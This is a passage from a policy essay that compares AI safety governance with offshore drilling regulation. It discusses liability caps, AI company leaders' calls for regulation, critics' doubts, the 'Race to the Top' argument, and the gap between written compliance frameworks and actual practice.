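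Liability also works badly when the damage could exceed what a company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose only the $1 trillion it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion a year. On financial grounds alone, it would spend no more than that to remove the risk.

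Nuclear power has the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability for an accident to the most insurance it can get, and Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on payments does not limit the damage. They also think AI companies should be responsible when someone misuses a poorly secured model, as nuclear operators are when poor security lets a third party cause harm.

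Weaker liability makes careless practice more likely in AI than in offshore drilling. Uncertainty about liability may make some AI companies more cautious, since no federal statute like the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 limits what a developer might have to pay. But that uncertainty gives executives little help in deciding how much to spend on any particular safeguard.

### Companies that ask for regulation

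API told MMS in 2009 that it saw no compelling reason for a mandatory safety programme. By contrast, leaders of four AI companies called for limits or rules around 30 November 2026, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments and audits. Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

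Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted to limit how capable AI becomes compared with people and to require developers to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. The two men wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit it.

In July, the companies' leaders, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, each published a plan. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about Washington's role, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

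The offshore industry asked for time when the regulator proposed a rule, whereas AI companies are asking for rules and much of the resistance comes from the White House. David Sacks dismissed a regulatory agency as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and warned that models would wait in long queues for approval (Fortune (2026)). The voluntary period could therefore last for years even if the leading companies sincerely want it to end.

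AI industry money also supports both sides of the political debate over safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safety rules and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors, according to Fortune (2025). By contrast, oil companies mostly spoke through API and its allies when MMS proposed its rule. A divided industry will find it harder to block a law, though legislators will hear conflicting advice about what the law should require.

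Critics doubt that OpenAI's calls for regulation are what they seem. In an interview about AI policy, West, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said "there's always a qualifier". She argued that OpenAI would ask for rules on models above some threshold, which left out everything it already sold.

That criticism fits Amodei's latest proposal less well. His rules would cover models that a company trains and uses only internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the tests. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm, whereas a company that wanted a law mainly for its own protection would probably ask for immunity. But he wants Congress to make companies wait at least four times as long as Anthropic chose to wait before using a new model to help improve its successors.

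Others think Anthropic's CEO asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a ban on superintelligent AI, responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and other critics appear in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### The case that AI companies will do better

Amodei offers the most developed argument that companies can raise one another's standards, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When a company adopts a responsible practice, some skilled people choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

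Pressure from customers and employees was weaker offshore. Few drivers choose a petrol station based on how the oil company cements its wells, and rig workers had less bargaining power than AI researchers. Many of the Deepwater Horizon's crew thought that colleagues feared reprisals for speaking up. By contrast, VandeHei and Allen relay that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Managers who ignore these employees risk losing them to a competitor.

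Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, which looks like the race working. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given its evaluators the full access employees have, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

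Amodei admits that the race works best when the most careful company is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also does not think the race is enough. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", he wrote in a passage that thezvi quotes. In a television interview in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies were making these decisions (Fortune).

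### The case that they will do worse

ARI writes that over two years each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments, and that no outside standard stopped them. It accepts that developers have the deepest technical knowledge and should advise the government, but argues that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". It therefore wants government to set the standards and, until a market of independent auditors exists, to check compliance too.

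In September, Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026) reported the objection that SAFA would assess the same companies that write its rules. API at least worked alongside a regulator that could adopt its standards and add to them.

Commercial pressure gives AI companies a reason to keep weakening their promises. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition can start a race to the bottom, but thinks this is why Amodei should not set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In his view, "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money" unless regulation changes what companies gain from it.

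Anthropic's behaviour since then only partly supports his view. It listed its shares in November, in the largest public offering in history, and announced the six-week delay about two weeks later. The shares rose that day, so investors did not obviously punish the company for the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept releasing their most advanced models while promising to moderate the pace.

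Legal duties may not help much if companies can satisfy them on paper. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a developer will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another that reflects what it really intends. The Chemical Safety Board found a similar gap offshore between written policies and actual practice. California could fine Anthropic for breaking the framework it filed, but probably couldn't enforce a stricter promise that appeared only in the other document.
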